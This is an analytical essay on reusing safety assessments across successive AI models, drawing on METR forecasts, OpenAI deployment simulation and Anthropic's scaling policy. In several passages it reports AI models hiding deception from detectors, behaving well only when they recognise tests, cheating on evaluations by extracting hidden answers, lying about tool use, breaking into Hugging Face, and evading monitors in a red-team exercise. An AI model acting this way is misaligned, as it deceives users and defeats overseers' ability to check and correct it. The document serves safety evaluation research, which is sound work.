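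Events in 2026 partly support Barak's view. In both the Hugging Face break-in and the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, people saw the misconduct before it caused a catastrophe. But GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its recent predecessor, which is a reason not to assume that conduct carries over even a short step from one model to the next. And we can't learn from either event how many models successfully hide bad tendencies, which is the critics' worry.

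Barak accepts that a lab has to generalise from safe situations to dangerous ones, so the disagreement is about how likely that is to work. A commenter who agreed with him observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and that the before-and-after argument doesn't by itself show that AI is a riskier case. Southern Nuclear could answer a similar question about China's electricity grid because it knew what set the speed of the reactor pumps. Nobody understands AI models well enough to work out in the same way whether a real chance to take over would change their behaviour.

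### When a lab trains until the tests pass

Even in safe situations, a good test result can be weaker evidence of good conduct than it seems if the lab used the tests to shape the model. Labs often test many checkpoints, adjust the training when they find a problem, and release a checkpoint that does well. The released model will then have passed most of the tests whether or not it behaves well in general.

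One reason is that a checkpoint can pass by luck. Suppose every checkpoint misbehaves in 1% of situations, and the test suite contains 100. A single checkpoint has about a 37% chance of a perfect score. If the lab tests five and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 90%, even though none is better than the others. Checkpoints from the same run would probably fail many of the same tests, so testing several would raise the chance by less. A fresh set of 100 situations would reveal misbehavior in the checkpoint chosen for its perfect score about 63% of the time.

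Training on the tests is a more serious problem than choosing among checkpoints, because the model may learn to handle those particular cases without changing elsewhere, and may also learn to hide bad behavior. Carlsmith thinks training a model against a deception detector is much more worrying than using the detector to check a finished model.

Suppose 10% of training runs produce a deceptive model, and a detector catches 80% of these and never flags an honest one. If the lab discards every flagged model and starts again, about 2% of the models it accepts will be deceptive. If it instead keeps training the flagged models until they pass, and half of them learn to conceal the deception rather than give it up, about 6% of the accepted models will be deceptive. If all of them learned to conceal it, the figure would be 10%, the same as with no detector. Starting again is expensive, and a lab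 that repeatedly has to do it should consider whether its 10% estimate was too low.

The lab can hold some tests back until it is ready to decide on release, and write new ones for each model. It can also look at early checkpoints, since a model that became deceptive during training would probably have made some mistakes while learning to hide it. This is decent evidence while models are clumsy at deception, but it gets weaker as they get better at it.

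The lab will probably take a light check from the test suite it already uses, because those tests are ready and it has the reference model's scores on them. But if it adjusted both models until they passed that suite, their scores match partly because of the adjustment. The comparison would be more informative if the lab tested both models at the same time, using tests that had influenced neither.

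### How far a small change in training can move conduct

The gradual-change argument assumes that a modest difference between two runs usually leads to a modest difference in conduct. Research on *emergent misalignment* has found exceptions, in which a model misbehaves broadly after a developer fine-tunes it (trains it further) on a narrow task. A model fine-tuned only to write insecure code, for instance, might start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and a lab that tested only its programming would miss this.

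Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misconduct is also uneven. A model may do badly on some questions and well on others, so a short check could miss the problem if it uses the wrong questions. Carlsmith imagines a much wider check, in which a lab could press a button after each change and see a summary of the model's behaviour across every situation that is safe to test. AI systems could write and run many of the tests, so the check might be broad and fairly cheap, though it still couldn't include the dangerous situations.

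Zhang and colleagues investigated what determines how a fine-tuned model behaves on each question. Its alignment scores usually differed from the original model's in both average and spread, but there were possible signs that the two sets of scores were correlated. The researchers could also predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model would be on particular questions, using the original model's internal activity as it read each evaluation question before any narrow fine-tuning.

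This is encouraging for reuse, because a measurement of the earlier model helped to predict the later one's conduct. But it predicts only where misconduct is likely to appear after a kind of training that researchers already know to be harmful. A lab usually needs to know whether a new and apparently harmless round of training will cause any misconduct at all.

Zhang and colleagues also compared how fine-tuning had shifted the model's internal activity on the training prompts and on the evaluation questions. The shifts had moderate to high overlap, which may help explain why training on a narrow task affects answers to unrelated questions. A lab might be able to get an early warning by checking whether a round of programming training has changed the model's internal activity on questions about honesty. It would first have to find out which shifts matter, since harmless training presumably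 causes some too.

### Two runs from the same recipe

Training involves chance. Two runs that differ only in their *random seed*, a number that determines such things as the order in which the model sees its examples, produce different models. If those models also behaved very differently, no reference model's conduct could reliably predict a successor's, because it wouldn't reliably predict even that of a model trained the same way with a different seed.

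One experiment by Zhang and colleagues bears on this indirectly. They repeated a single narrow fine-tuning with different learning schedules, which control how strongly each stage of training changes the model, to see whether the same data could produce a better-behaved model. They found no run that learned the task as well and had better alignment scores overall, which suggests the data mattered more than the path the training took. But they used only one fine-tuning task and varied the schedule rather than the random seed, and their search may have missed a better-behaved model.

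A lab could study the question directly by training several copies that differ only in their random seeds, much as a drug company tests several consecutive batches from a new bioreactor. The results would help estimate the chance of an important difference, for which the earlier calculation used an invented figure of 5%. If 20 copies all behaved alike, the lab could be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of such runs turn out differently. Lowering that limit to under 5% would take 59 copies. A lab can afford that many repeats of a short round of fine-tuning, but hardly of a leading model's whole training.

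The measured variation would also be a minimum, because it would cover only the differences that arise when the lab changes nothing on purpose, and a real successor has new data, new tools and often a new training method. If the copies behaved differently, the lab would know not to rely on a single reference model, but it would still have to find out what its deliberate changes had done even if the copies behaved alike.

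### When the successor is better at recognising tests

Barak agrees with his critics that models are becoming more aware of their situation, including whether someone is testing them. A co-author of his on a study of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, disagreed with him about what labs would then see. The co-author thought the rate of observed misbehaviour would by default fall to zero, partly because labs would train against the misbehaviour they saw without fixing its cause, and that this fall would look like progress.

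The measured rate of misbehaviour can fall because the successor behaves better or because it recognises more tests. Suppose the reference model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it takes to be real, the successor misbehaves in 3%, and neither misbehaves when it recognises a test. If the reference model recognises 10% of tests and the successor recognises 60%, the lab will measure rates of 1.8% and 1.2%. The measured rate falls by a third even though the successor misbehaves 50% more often in situations it takes to be real.

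The lab could correct for this if it knew how often each model recognised a test. It can count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it might be in a test, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Carlsmith points out that telling fake opportunities from real ones is a capability that a lab can measure in safe settings. The lab could show the model a button that supposedly lets it take over the world and ask whether the button is real, without letting the model press it. This works only if the model tries its best to answer correctly, and a model that wanted to hide the ability would have a reason not to.

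Making tests more realistic helps, but the model may still have an advantage, because spotting a fake is sometimes much easier than making a convincing one. Carlsmith's example is RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has factored. A lab can't fake the factors, since the model could check them with one multiplication. But a model that waited for such proof that it was outside a test before acting might wait too long, because safety research would continue in the meantime.

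A lab that wants to reuse a conduct result should measure how well both models recognise tests before comparing their misconduct rates. If the successor is much better at recognising tests, a lower rate of misconduct is no reason to skip the full assessment.

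## Forecasting a later model's risks from an earlier one

By mid-2026, two organisations had published forecasts about AI models that anyone could compare with later measurements. METR estimated how capable OpenAI's next models might become, based on how fast earlier ones had improved. OpenAI replayed old conversations with new models to estimate how often those models would misbehave after release.

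### Testing the new model or leaving a margin

A developer can show that a new model isn't dangerous by testing it, or by testing a similar earlier model and requiring that model to be far enough below the danger level that the new one should be below it too.

The second approach needs a safety margin for both capability growth and measurement error. Suppose a lab thinks a model becomes dangerous once it can do tasks that take a human expert 40 hours. The length of task that models can do doubles every four months, and the lab wants each assessment to last six months. In six months the length grows by a factor of about 2.8, so the earlier model has to score below about 14 hours. If the measurement could also be too low by a factor of two, the limit is about 7 hours.

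Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list the assumptions behind such forecasts. Some easier skill must always appear before the dangerous one, and the developer must test for it often enough to catch it in time. The developer must also track everything that makes models more capable, including better data and algorithms, and know how to turn this into an accurate forecast. They thought developers might manage the tracking, but that nobody could rigorously justify the claim that an easier skill always appears first. A record of accurate forecasts would have given some confidence, but in 2024 no such record existed.

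OpenAI's release of o1 in 2024 shows how a developer can end up relying on tests of an earlier model. OpenAI generally tested the model it meant to release, but it ran some of o1's tests on a weaker checkpoint, which did worse on a few of them than o1-preview, a version that was already public. Critics guessed that OpenAI had started the tests early to avoid rushing them as it had with GPT-4o. They objected that it seemed to have left no safety margin for the difference between the checkpoint and the final model, so it might have missed dangers in the final model that weren't obvious. They also credited OpenAI for publishing results that made it look bad.

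Outside testers can have the same problem, as AISI did when a stronger checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview followed the one it had first tested.

When OpenAI released o1, Google DeepMind had said it would use a margin but hadn't yet set one. Anthropic's first policy used one, requiring new tests after a set amount of extra computation or time.

### METR's six-month judgement

In November 2025, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, and used the result to judge the risks of models that OpenAI hadn't built yet. METR was concerned about AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster, and about "rogue replication", in which AI systems obtain the computers and money they need to run independently and avoid being shut down. Either could happen inside the company before a release, so METR wanted to know what OpenAI might have in six months.

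METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes 50% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a human. It gives the model software tasks, most of which human experts have been timed on, and fits a curve of success rate against task length. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes, so the new model was roughly where the trend predicted.

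To get a cautious forecast, METR resampled its data many times. Each sample gave a slightly different time horizon for the model and a slightly different growth rate for OpenAI's models. METR then projected each time horizon forward at that sample's growth rate. It started the projections 60 days early, in case an equally capable model had already existed inside OpenAI for that long. For each future date, it used the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded.

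This calculation gave 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. By comparison, a time horizon that started at 2 hours 42 minutes and doubled every four months would reach about nine hours after seven months (roughly the time to April plus the 60 days). METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would give less than 20 hours.

METR still had to show that 20 hours was safe. A model at that level would fail at least half the time on longer tasks, such as rebuilding a video game just by interacting with it. METR argued that making researchers ten times faster would take almost complete automation, because checking an AI's code in detail takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. Rogue replication would mean working reliably while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it, and AI agents had usually done worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks. These arguments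 are plausible, but they depend on METR's judgement, and the statistics can't confirm them.

The conclusion that the risk was low covered only the two risks, for six months. METR did not assess the model's alignment, its usefulness for biological weapons, its persuasiveness, or most kinds of sabotage inside the lab. It also said that the forecast would no longer apply if an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power broke the trend.

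METR's earlier judgement on GPT-5 covered any further "incremental development". METR defined this as an improvement no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, with no important change in the model's design or in the tools and access it had. METR later noticed that this definition was circular, because OpenAI would have to measure a new model's improvement to find out whether the judgement covered it. METR then decided to define future limits by things a developer knows in advance, such as time and computing power.

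METR also relied on statements from OpenAI that it could not check. OpenAI said, for example, that it hadn't suppressed the model's abilities or directly trained it to hide its reasoning, and that it had shared any techniques known to improve performance drastically. OpenAI also had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions based on confidential information. METR warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight.

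The testing was hurried too. On 12 November, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the checkpoint METR was testing, and that METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

### What METR measured in 2026

The forecast seems to have held. As of 20 March 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured for any company's model was 11 hours 59 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so no OpenAI model it had measured had passed the 13 hours 25 minutes forecast for April.

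But the measurements had become much less certain. Earlier that month, METR had corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Without the correction, the figure for Opus 4.6 could have been as high as 15 hours, though METR's forecast had also used the uncorrected method. Leaving out the publicly available tasks would lower the figure for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, which METR attributed mostly to chance, because a handful of tasks can have a large effect.

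Few long tasks were available for testing. METR (2026) had enlarged its collection in January to 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

The best check on the forecast is probably GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose results METR (2026) published on 26 June. If OpenAI had an equally capable model 60 days earlier, as the forecast allowed, it would have had it in late April. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

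| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 2 hours 42 minutes | About 11 hours |
| Counted as success | 3 hours 50 minutes | Over 270 hours |
| Left out | Not reported | 71 hours |

Under the standard method, GPT-5.6 Sol is below the forecast limit, but the confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion agrees with the November forecast but only weakly supports it, because the forecast was itself based on the trend continuing.

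METR could hardly have renewed the forecast by the same method. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results, has warned since May 2026 that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. A projection from an unreliable figure would also be unreliable. The page also listed GPT-5.5 among recent models without a measurement.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) looked at such risks more directly, by assessing the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. In an exercise that METR (2026) describes, a researcher acting as a misbehaving AI disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read his or her notes and planning. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher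 did. That conclusion depends on models continuing to write down their plans, not on the trend in time horizons.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, about two months after the six-month judgement expired. The break-in was not in itself either of the risks METR had assessed, so it doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. But it illustrates why readers should apply a "low risk" judgement only to the risks and dates it was written for.

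### Replaying conversations with a new model

METR's method predicts what a model will be able to do, but it can't predict how often a model will lie to its users. OpenAI has tried to forecast that with what it calls *deployment simulation*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
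2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Use another model to grade the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour. The rate of each kind is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked the current model to look up train times. OpenAI removes the current model's answer and has the new model write one. A grader then checks whether the new model claims to have searched when it didn't.

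This method relies less on the earlier model than METR's does. OpenAI observes the new model's replies, so it doesn't have to assume that the new model will behave like the old one. It assumes only that people will use both models in much the same way.

The replayed conversations also look real to a model. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether its conversations came from real use or a test, it labelled about 5% of both the real and the replayed ones as tests, but correctly labelled nearly all of the conventional tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would therefore have much less opportunity to hide bad behaviour in a replay, at least in ordinary chat.

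Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour for each of the last three models. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, but the team publicly registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

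### How accurate the forecasts were

The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), though the worst errors were about ten times larger. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would have been about 7 or 15. The results for GPT-5.4 varied widely between behaviours, as these six show:

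| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. This behavior was about 21 times as common as forecast.

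Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two simpler methods. The first used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had caused trouble before. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where the prompts produced no failures in any model and so couldn't predict a change.

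The simulation's estimates for GPT-5.4 were also better than those from the Challenging Prompts for six of nine behaviours. The overall advantage was barely statistically significant, and the researchers don't count it as confirmation because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the results.

The second method used each behaviour's rate in GPT-5.2 as the forecast for GPT-5.4, which is what a lab does when it reuses an old measurement of conduct unchanged. The simulation's forecast was better for 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It was better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. A lab can't choose the better method for each behaviour, because it doesn't know beforehand which rates will change.

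Reusing the old rates did not work well either. The rates of more than half of the 20 behaviours rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Lying about tools more than tripled, which a lab that reused GPT-5.2's result would have missed.

Some of these changes may have had little to do with the new model. At the median, the rate of a behaviour varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Users' requests change over time, and OpenAI also changes a model's standing instructions after release.

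To find the source of their errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have produced the same rates as real use. The rates differed, and this mismatch explained most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software that serves users, which they say they have since fixed. Without the mismatch, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. But they worked this out after seeing the results, so only forecasts for later models can show whether the fix worked.

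Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. When the team repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the forecasts correctly identified the better of two models about 64% of the time. An outside auditor could use such forecasts to check whether a developer's were plausible, but probably not to approve a release.

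### When the model uses tools

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model can act. An agent working on a program may make hundreds of requests to other software, and each result depends on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. A lab could connect the new model to the real systems, but then the model could leak data or damage files during the test.

OpenAI's answer is to have a second model simulate the responses. It tested this on about 120,000 sessions of its employees using Codex, its programming agent. The second model could see what had happened in the original session, run commands on a copy of the code from that time, and look up past responses to similar requests. It also had read-only access to some network services. Another model was then asked to pick the real session from a pair. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second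 model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, when it had all of them.

Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 also gave misbehaviour rates close to the real ones. The forecasts for GPT-5.5 are a harder test, because a new model may do things the old one never tried, which makes the record of the original session less useful. The simulation is probably least reliable for a model that is much better at hacking. If the new model attacked a flaw that nobody knew about, the second model would have to guess whether the attack worked.

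Other companies have had similar trouble. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents with simulated customers. In these tests, tools that would change a customer's records return made-up responses. Most of the engineering work went into connecting the simulation to the bank's systems. Nubank uses the method to find faults early but still bases deployment decisions on results from real customers.

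### What a successful forecast can justify

A good record of forecasts would let a lab set a safety margin for common kinds of misconduct, which is otherwise hard to do. Most of OpenAI's forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, so a lab could require each forecast to be no more than a fifth of the rate it would accept. This wouldn't always be enough, though. If OpenAI had been willing to accept calculator hacking in 20 of every 100,000 replies, its forecast of 1.7 would have passed even with a tenfold margin, but the real rate was 35.

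A mistaken forecast may be tolerable for misconduct of this kind, because the lab can measure the real rate soon after release. A regulator could approve the model on the condition that the developer publishes its forecasts and restricts or withdraws the model if the real rates are much higher. That would be reasonable for a chatbot that sometimes falsely claims to have done a search, because the harm from each case is small and the lab can correct it.

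A simulation that shows no failures can't rule out a catastrophe that must never happen, because the failure may be too rare to appear in it. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, but it would happen about ten times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations.

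Williams and colleagues suggest choosing more of the conversations likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for this. But that can find only failures that some old conversation would provoke. If a lab gives its new model a web browser or control of a bank account for the first time, no old conversation shows what the model will do with that access. Even without new tools, people may ask a more capable model for things they never asked the old one. The lab would need to test these uses directly.

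The forecasts also depend on graders noticing misconduct, and to detect deception, graders often rely on the model's written reasoning. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was easy to see, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if a later model showed much less misconduct, since the model might have learned to hide it.

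## Anthropic's rules for when an earlier assessment still holds

METR found that it could not tell whether a new model was an "incremental" improvement without first measuring it. Anthropic has been looking for a workable rule for when an earlier assessment still holds since September 2023, when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes involving its models. Until 2026, the policy set how much a model could improve before Anthropic had to repeat its full assessment. Anthropic has since replaced that threshold with regular reports that each cover all its models and explain in some detail what it carries over from one model's assessment to the next.

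### A limit on growth and a limit on time

Under version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even partway through training. It also had to test every three months to account for later gains from fine-tuning, prompting and tools.

Anthropic also wanted its tests to flag a model while its effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that barely passed could then have its effective compute increased fourfold before the next tests and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level.

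Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the fourfold limit but extended the time limit from three months to six. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also reports that it finished its latest evaluations three days after the deadline, and that the delay let staff get better at drawing out the model's abilities. A longer interval should make each assessment more accurate, but the company then relies on it for longer while its models keep changing.

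Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin at the same time. It hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin, and it couldn't predict such margins confidently with its methods, so staff had to make informal forecasts.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the same limits. Staff began with a preliminary assessment, a light check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. A model qualified if automated tests showed a fourfold gain in effective compute, or if six months of post-training improvements had accumulated. Otherwise "no further testing is necessary", although the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, could still order a comprehensive assessment.

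Anthropic defined effective compute by a model's scores before post-training. A model's effective compute had grown fourfold if its scores had improved as much as the baseline model's would have with four times the training computation. Anthropic had no good measure of how much post-training added, so it measured post-training progress in months.

In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that the company had promised only to check "routinely" whether a model had reached either limit. He wanted a commitment to a full assessment at least every six months. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the update replied that the policy already contained one. Another commenter thought the real change was that the deadline now applied to starting the tests rather than finishing them, which made sense because nobody knows in advance how long good tests will take. Stein-Perlman accepted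 that Anthropic surely intended to wait no longer than six months, but said that the loose wording made it harder to state what the company had promised.

A larger weakness was that both limits were about capability. A short round of fine-tuning can change a model's behavior while barely changing its effective compute, and version 2.2 would not have required a new assessment for that alone.

The policy was stricter when the earlier assessment had found a dangerous capability. Once a model needed the stronger security that Anthropic called ASL-3, the company could not train another model with equal or greater effective compute until that security was in place, even if it had not shown that the new model had the dangerous capability too.

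### Which model to measure from

The fourfold limit works only if the company keeps measuring from the last model it fully assessed. Suppose it fully assesses model A and then trains a series of models, each with three times the effective compute of the one before. The table ignores the time limit.

| Model | Effective compute (A = 1) | Measured from the last full assessment | Measured from the previous model |
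|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Full assessment | Full assessment |
| B | 3 | 3 times A, so none needed | 3 times A, so none needed |
| C | 9 | 9 times A, so full assessment | 3 times B, so none needed |
| D | 27 | 3 times C, so none needed | 3 times C, so none needed |
| E | 81 | 9 times C, so full assessment | 3 times D, so none needed |

If the company measures from the last full assessment, it assesses every second model. If it measures from the previous model, it never assesses another model, even though E has 81 times the effective compute of A. Anthropic's version 2.2 required measuring from the last full assessment.

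Even the first method lets C reach nine times A's effective compute before the company tests it fully, which exceeds the old sixfold margin. Version 1.0 avoided this by requiring tests partway through training. The company would have tested C at four times A's effective compute, and the finished model would have had only 2.25 times the effective compute of the tested checkpoint.

The time limit also stops the drift eventually, provided that the six months are counted from the last full assessment. If a new model appeared every six weeks, the fifth successor would be the first to arrive after the limit, and by then effective compute would have grown 243-fold.

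### What version 3 requires

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The company argued that if it paused alone to add protections, developers with weaker ones would set the pace. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards if it couldn't show that a model was safely below a danger threshold, and to restrict the model if it couldn't strengthen them. Version 3 requires it to publish its reasoning and leaves the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes its authors' first reaction as "rather negative", because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but adds that the company did not lower any of its existing protections.

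There is no longer a numerical limit on growth. Section 3.1 of version 3.4 requires Anthropic to publish three kinds of analysis:

- *Every three to six months*, a Risk Report. It covers all models in public use on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that Anthropic has judged could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports.
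- *When it releases a model* that it determines is "significantly more capable" than "all models for which we have publicly analyzed risks", an analysis of that model. The risks in question are chemical and biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings, and automated research.
- *"Within 30 days of determining"* that a model in internal use could pose risks of misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of every model it has publicly analysed, an analysis of that model.

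An analysis of a single model might explain how its capabilities and propensities "affect or change prior analyses". Anthropic can therefore keep the earlier argument and describe what is different.

Anthropic compares a new model with any model whose risks it has analysed publicly, including in a system card, the document of test results it publishes with each new model. If B's system card covers these risks, Anthropic judges C against B. If Anthropic didn't consider a threefold gain significant, none of B, C, D or E would need a separate analysis. This is the same drift as in the right-hand column of the table.

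This drift matters less than it would have under version 2.2, because each of those models would still have a system card with its own tests, and the next Risk Report would cover all of them. Anthropic would reuse only the argument about overall risk. But the drift could continue for up to six months, and nobody outside the company can say what counts as "significantly". The European Union's rule, by contrast, limits which models may serve as a reference.

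The 30 days for an internal model also run from Anthropic's determination rather than from the day staff start using the model, so a slow decision delays the deadline. About once a year, an outside firm must check whether Anthropic has followed its procedures. The firm could find that an analysis was late, but its review isn't meant to assess whether Anthropic was right to consider two models similar. Outside review of a Risk Report's substance is required only if the report is both heavily redacted and covers a model that could automate AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for it.

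Anthropic's rules allow it to analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. In a footnote to its recommendations for the whole industry, it suggests that one analysis might cover "a broad category of models", so that developers wouldn't need a new one for each release. The footnote doesn't explain how to decide which models belong in a category.

### The February 2026 report

Version 3.4 gives little guidance on how to decide whether an old argument still holds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, gives much more. It focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time, and covers other models more briefly.

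To assess the risk of its models helping with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic analysed the most capable model at each of two levels of protection, Opus 4.6 at the higher level and the older Claude Sonnet 4 at the lower one. If Sonnet 4 is safe enough at the lower level, less capable models should be too. This is a sensible way to cover many models with one assessment, as long as Anthropic can rank them by their ability to help with these weapons.

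Models can't be ranked this way for conduct, so Anthropic relied partly on its experience with Claude Opus 4.5, the immediate predecessor of Opus 4.6. It had released Opus 4.5 to a very large number of users and used it for important work inside the company. If that model had been consistently pursuing harmful goals, Anthropic would probably have seen warning signs, and it had seen none. Anthropic considered the two models similar enough in training and capability that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have such goals either.

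Anthropic warned that this was "not a fully general form of argument" and could not show in advance that all its future models would be safe. The argument requires a predecessor that was trained similarly and was not dramatically less capable, and a good view of how that predecessor behaved in use. Even then, someone could tamper with the successor's training data. A misaligned model might also avoid ever risking being caught, so its clean record would be weak evidence of safety. Anthropic thought current models were very unlikely to do this unless an earlier model had tried and failed. Barak's argument from gradual change is similar.

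The value of a clean record depends on how closely Anthropic was watching. For more than 90% of employees, a monitor based on Opus 4.5 checked at least a tenth of the code changes and commands that Claude produced in Anthropic's programming tool. It flagged about 10,000 cases a week. Other Claude models filtered and summarised these, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In a pilot test, the monitor caught 91% of 187 invented attacks. This level of monitoring would probably reveal a model that misbehaved often, but could easily miss one that did so rarely and carefully.

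Anthropic drew on experience but also gave Opus 4.6 a new alignment assessment, with simulated situations, outside testing and some study of the model's internal activity. This revealed a change that Anthropic would have missed if it had reused the result for Opus 4.5. When researchers had tried to make Opus 4.5 scheme, it couldn't do so subtly, and Anthropic took this as evidence that Opus 4.6 would be unable to fool all of its tests. But in the new assessment, Opus 4.6 was "significantly stronger than prior models" at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when told to. Anthropic called this concerning, though not enough to undermine its other conclusions.

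The old and new evidence were not fully independent. Anthropic used Opus 4.5 and earlier models to run and score parts of the assessment. It trusted these models mainly because people had spent dozens of hours checking the models' work, and partly because Opus 4.5 had behaved well in use. A hidden fault in Opus 4.5 could have made both its record in use and the new test scores look better than they should.

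### When the February argument would stop applying

Anthropic also listed changes that would cast doubt on the report's argument about sabotage by its models. These are some of them:

| What the argument relies on | A change that would call it into question |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has audited every widely used model | Broad use of a newly fine-tuned model |
| Models can't defeat the audit | Reasoning gains over Opus 4.6 worth at least three months of progress at the early-2025 pace |
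| People can read the model's reasoning | A competitive new model that does far more of its reasoning outside readable text |
| Safeguards outside the model still work | A score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of secret sabotage |
| Progress is gradual | Five times as much reinforcement learning as the previous model, or gains worth five times the compute |
| People oversee safety research | A critical safety task in which models do nearly all the work and no expert reviews it closely |

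The first row corrects the main weakness of the fourfold rule. Because a little fine-tuning can change a model's alignment, Anthropic expected nearly every new model to need at least a light check. The exception was a small patch that used less than 5% of the original fine-tuning computation and that the company had good reason to think harmless. For a new model fine-tuned from the same base with similar methods and at a similar scale, the check might consist of automated tests of behaviour, a review of the training data, and SHADE-Arena. If the results were no worse than Opus 4.6's, the February argument would still apply.

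The rows don't all use the same reference model. The limit on reasoning gains is measured from Opus 4.6, so small improvements add up until they reach it. The fivefold limit is measured from "the previous nontrivially deployed model covered by this risk report". If a successor counts as covered once it has passed its light check, two successive threefold increases would be allowed, for a ninefold increase in total. Such a large change would probably exceed the reasoning limit, which is a good reason to measure at least one limit from a fixed starting point. The reasoning limit could also be reached quickly. If progress continued at the early-2025 pace, the February argument would need more support after three months, but the next report might not appear for six months.

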